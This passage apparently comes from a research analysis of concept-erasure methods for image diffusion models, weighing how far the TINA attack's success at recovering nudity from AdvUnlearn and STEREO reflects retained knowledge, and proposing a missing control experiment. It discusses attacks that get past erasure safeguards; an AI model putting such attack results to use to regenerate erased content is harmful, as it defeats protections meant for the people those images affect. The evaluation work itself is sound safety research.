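The last row of the table, however, may overstate what the erased models retain, because TINA starts from a picture of the concept and could rebuild such pictures even with an untrained denoiser. This hardly matters for AdvUnlearn, since including TINA raises its total only from 109 successes to 112. For STEREO, including TINA raises the total from 36 to 115.

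Xiang and colleagues have not published a control for nudity, which would test TINA on a competent model that had never learned the concept. If TINA rebuilt 60% of the same pictures on that model, residual knowledge would account for about 21 percentage points of STEREO's 80.99%, and if it rebuilt 80%, for only about 1 point. Without that control, 25.35% is the highest rate in STEREO's column that clearly reflects what the model itself can still draw.
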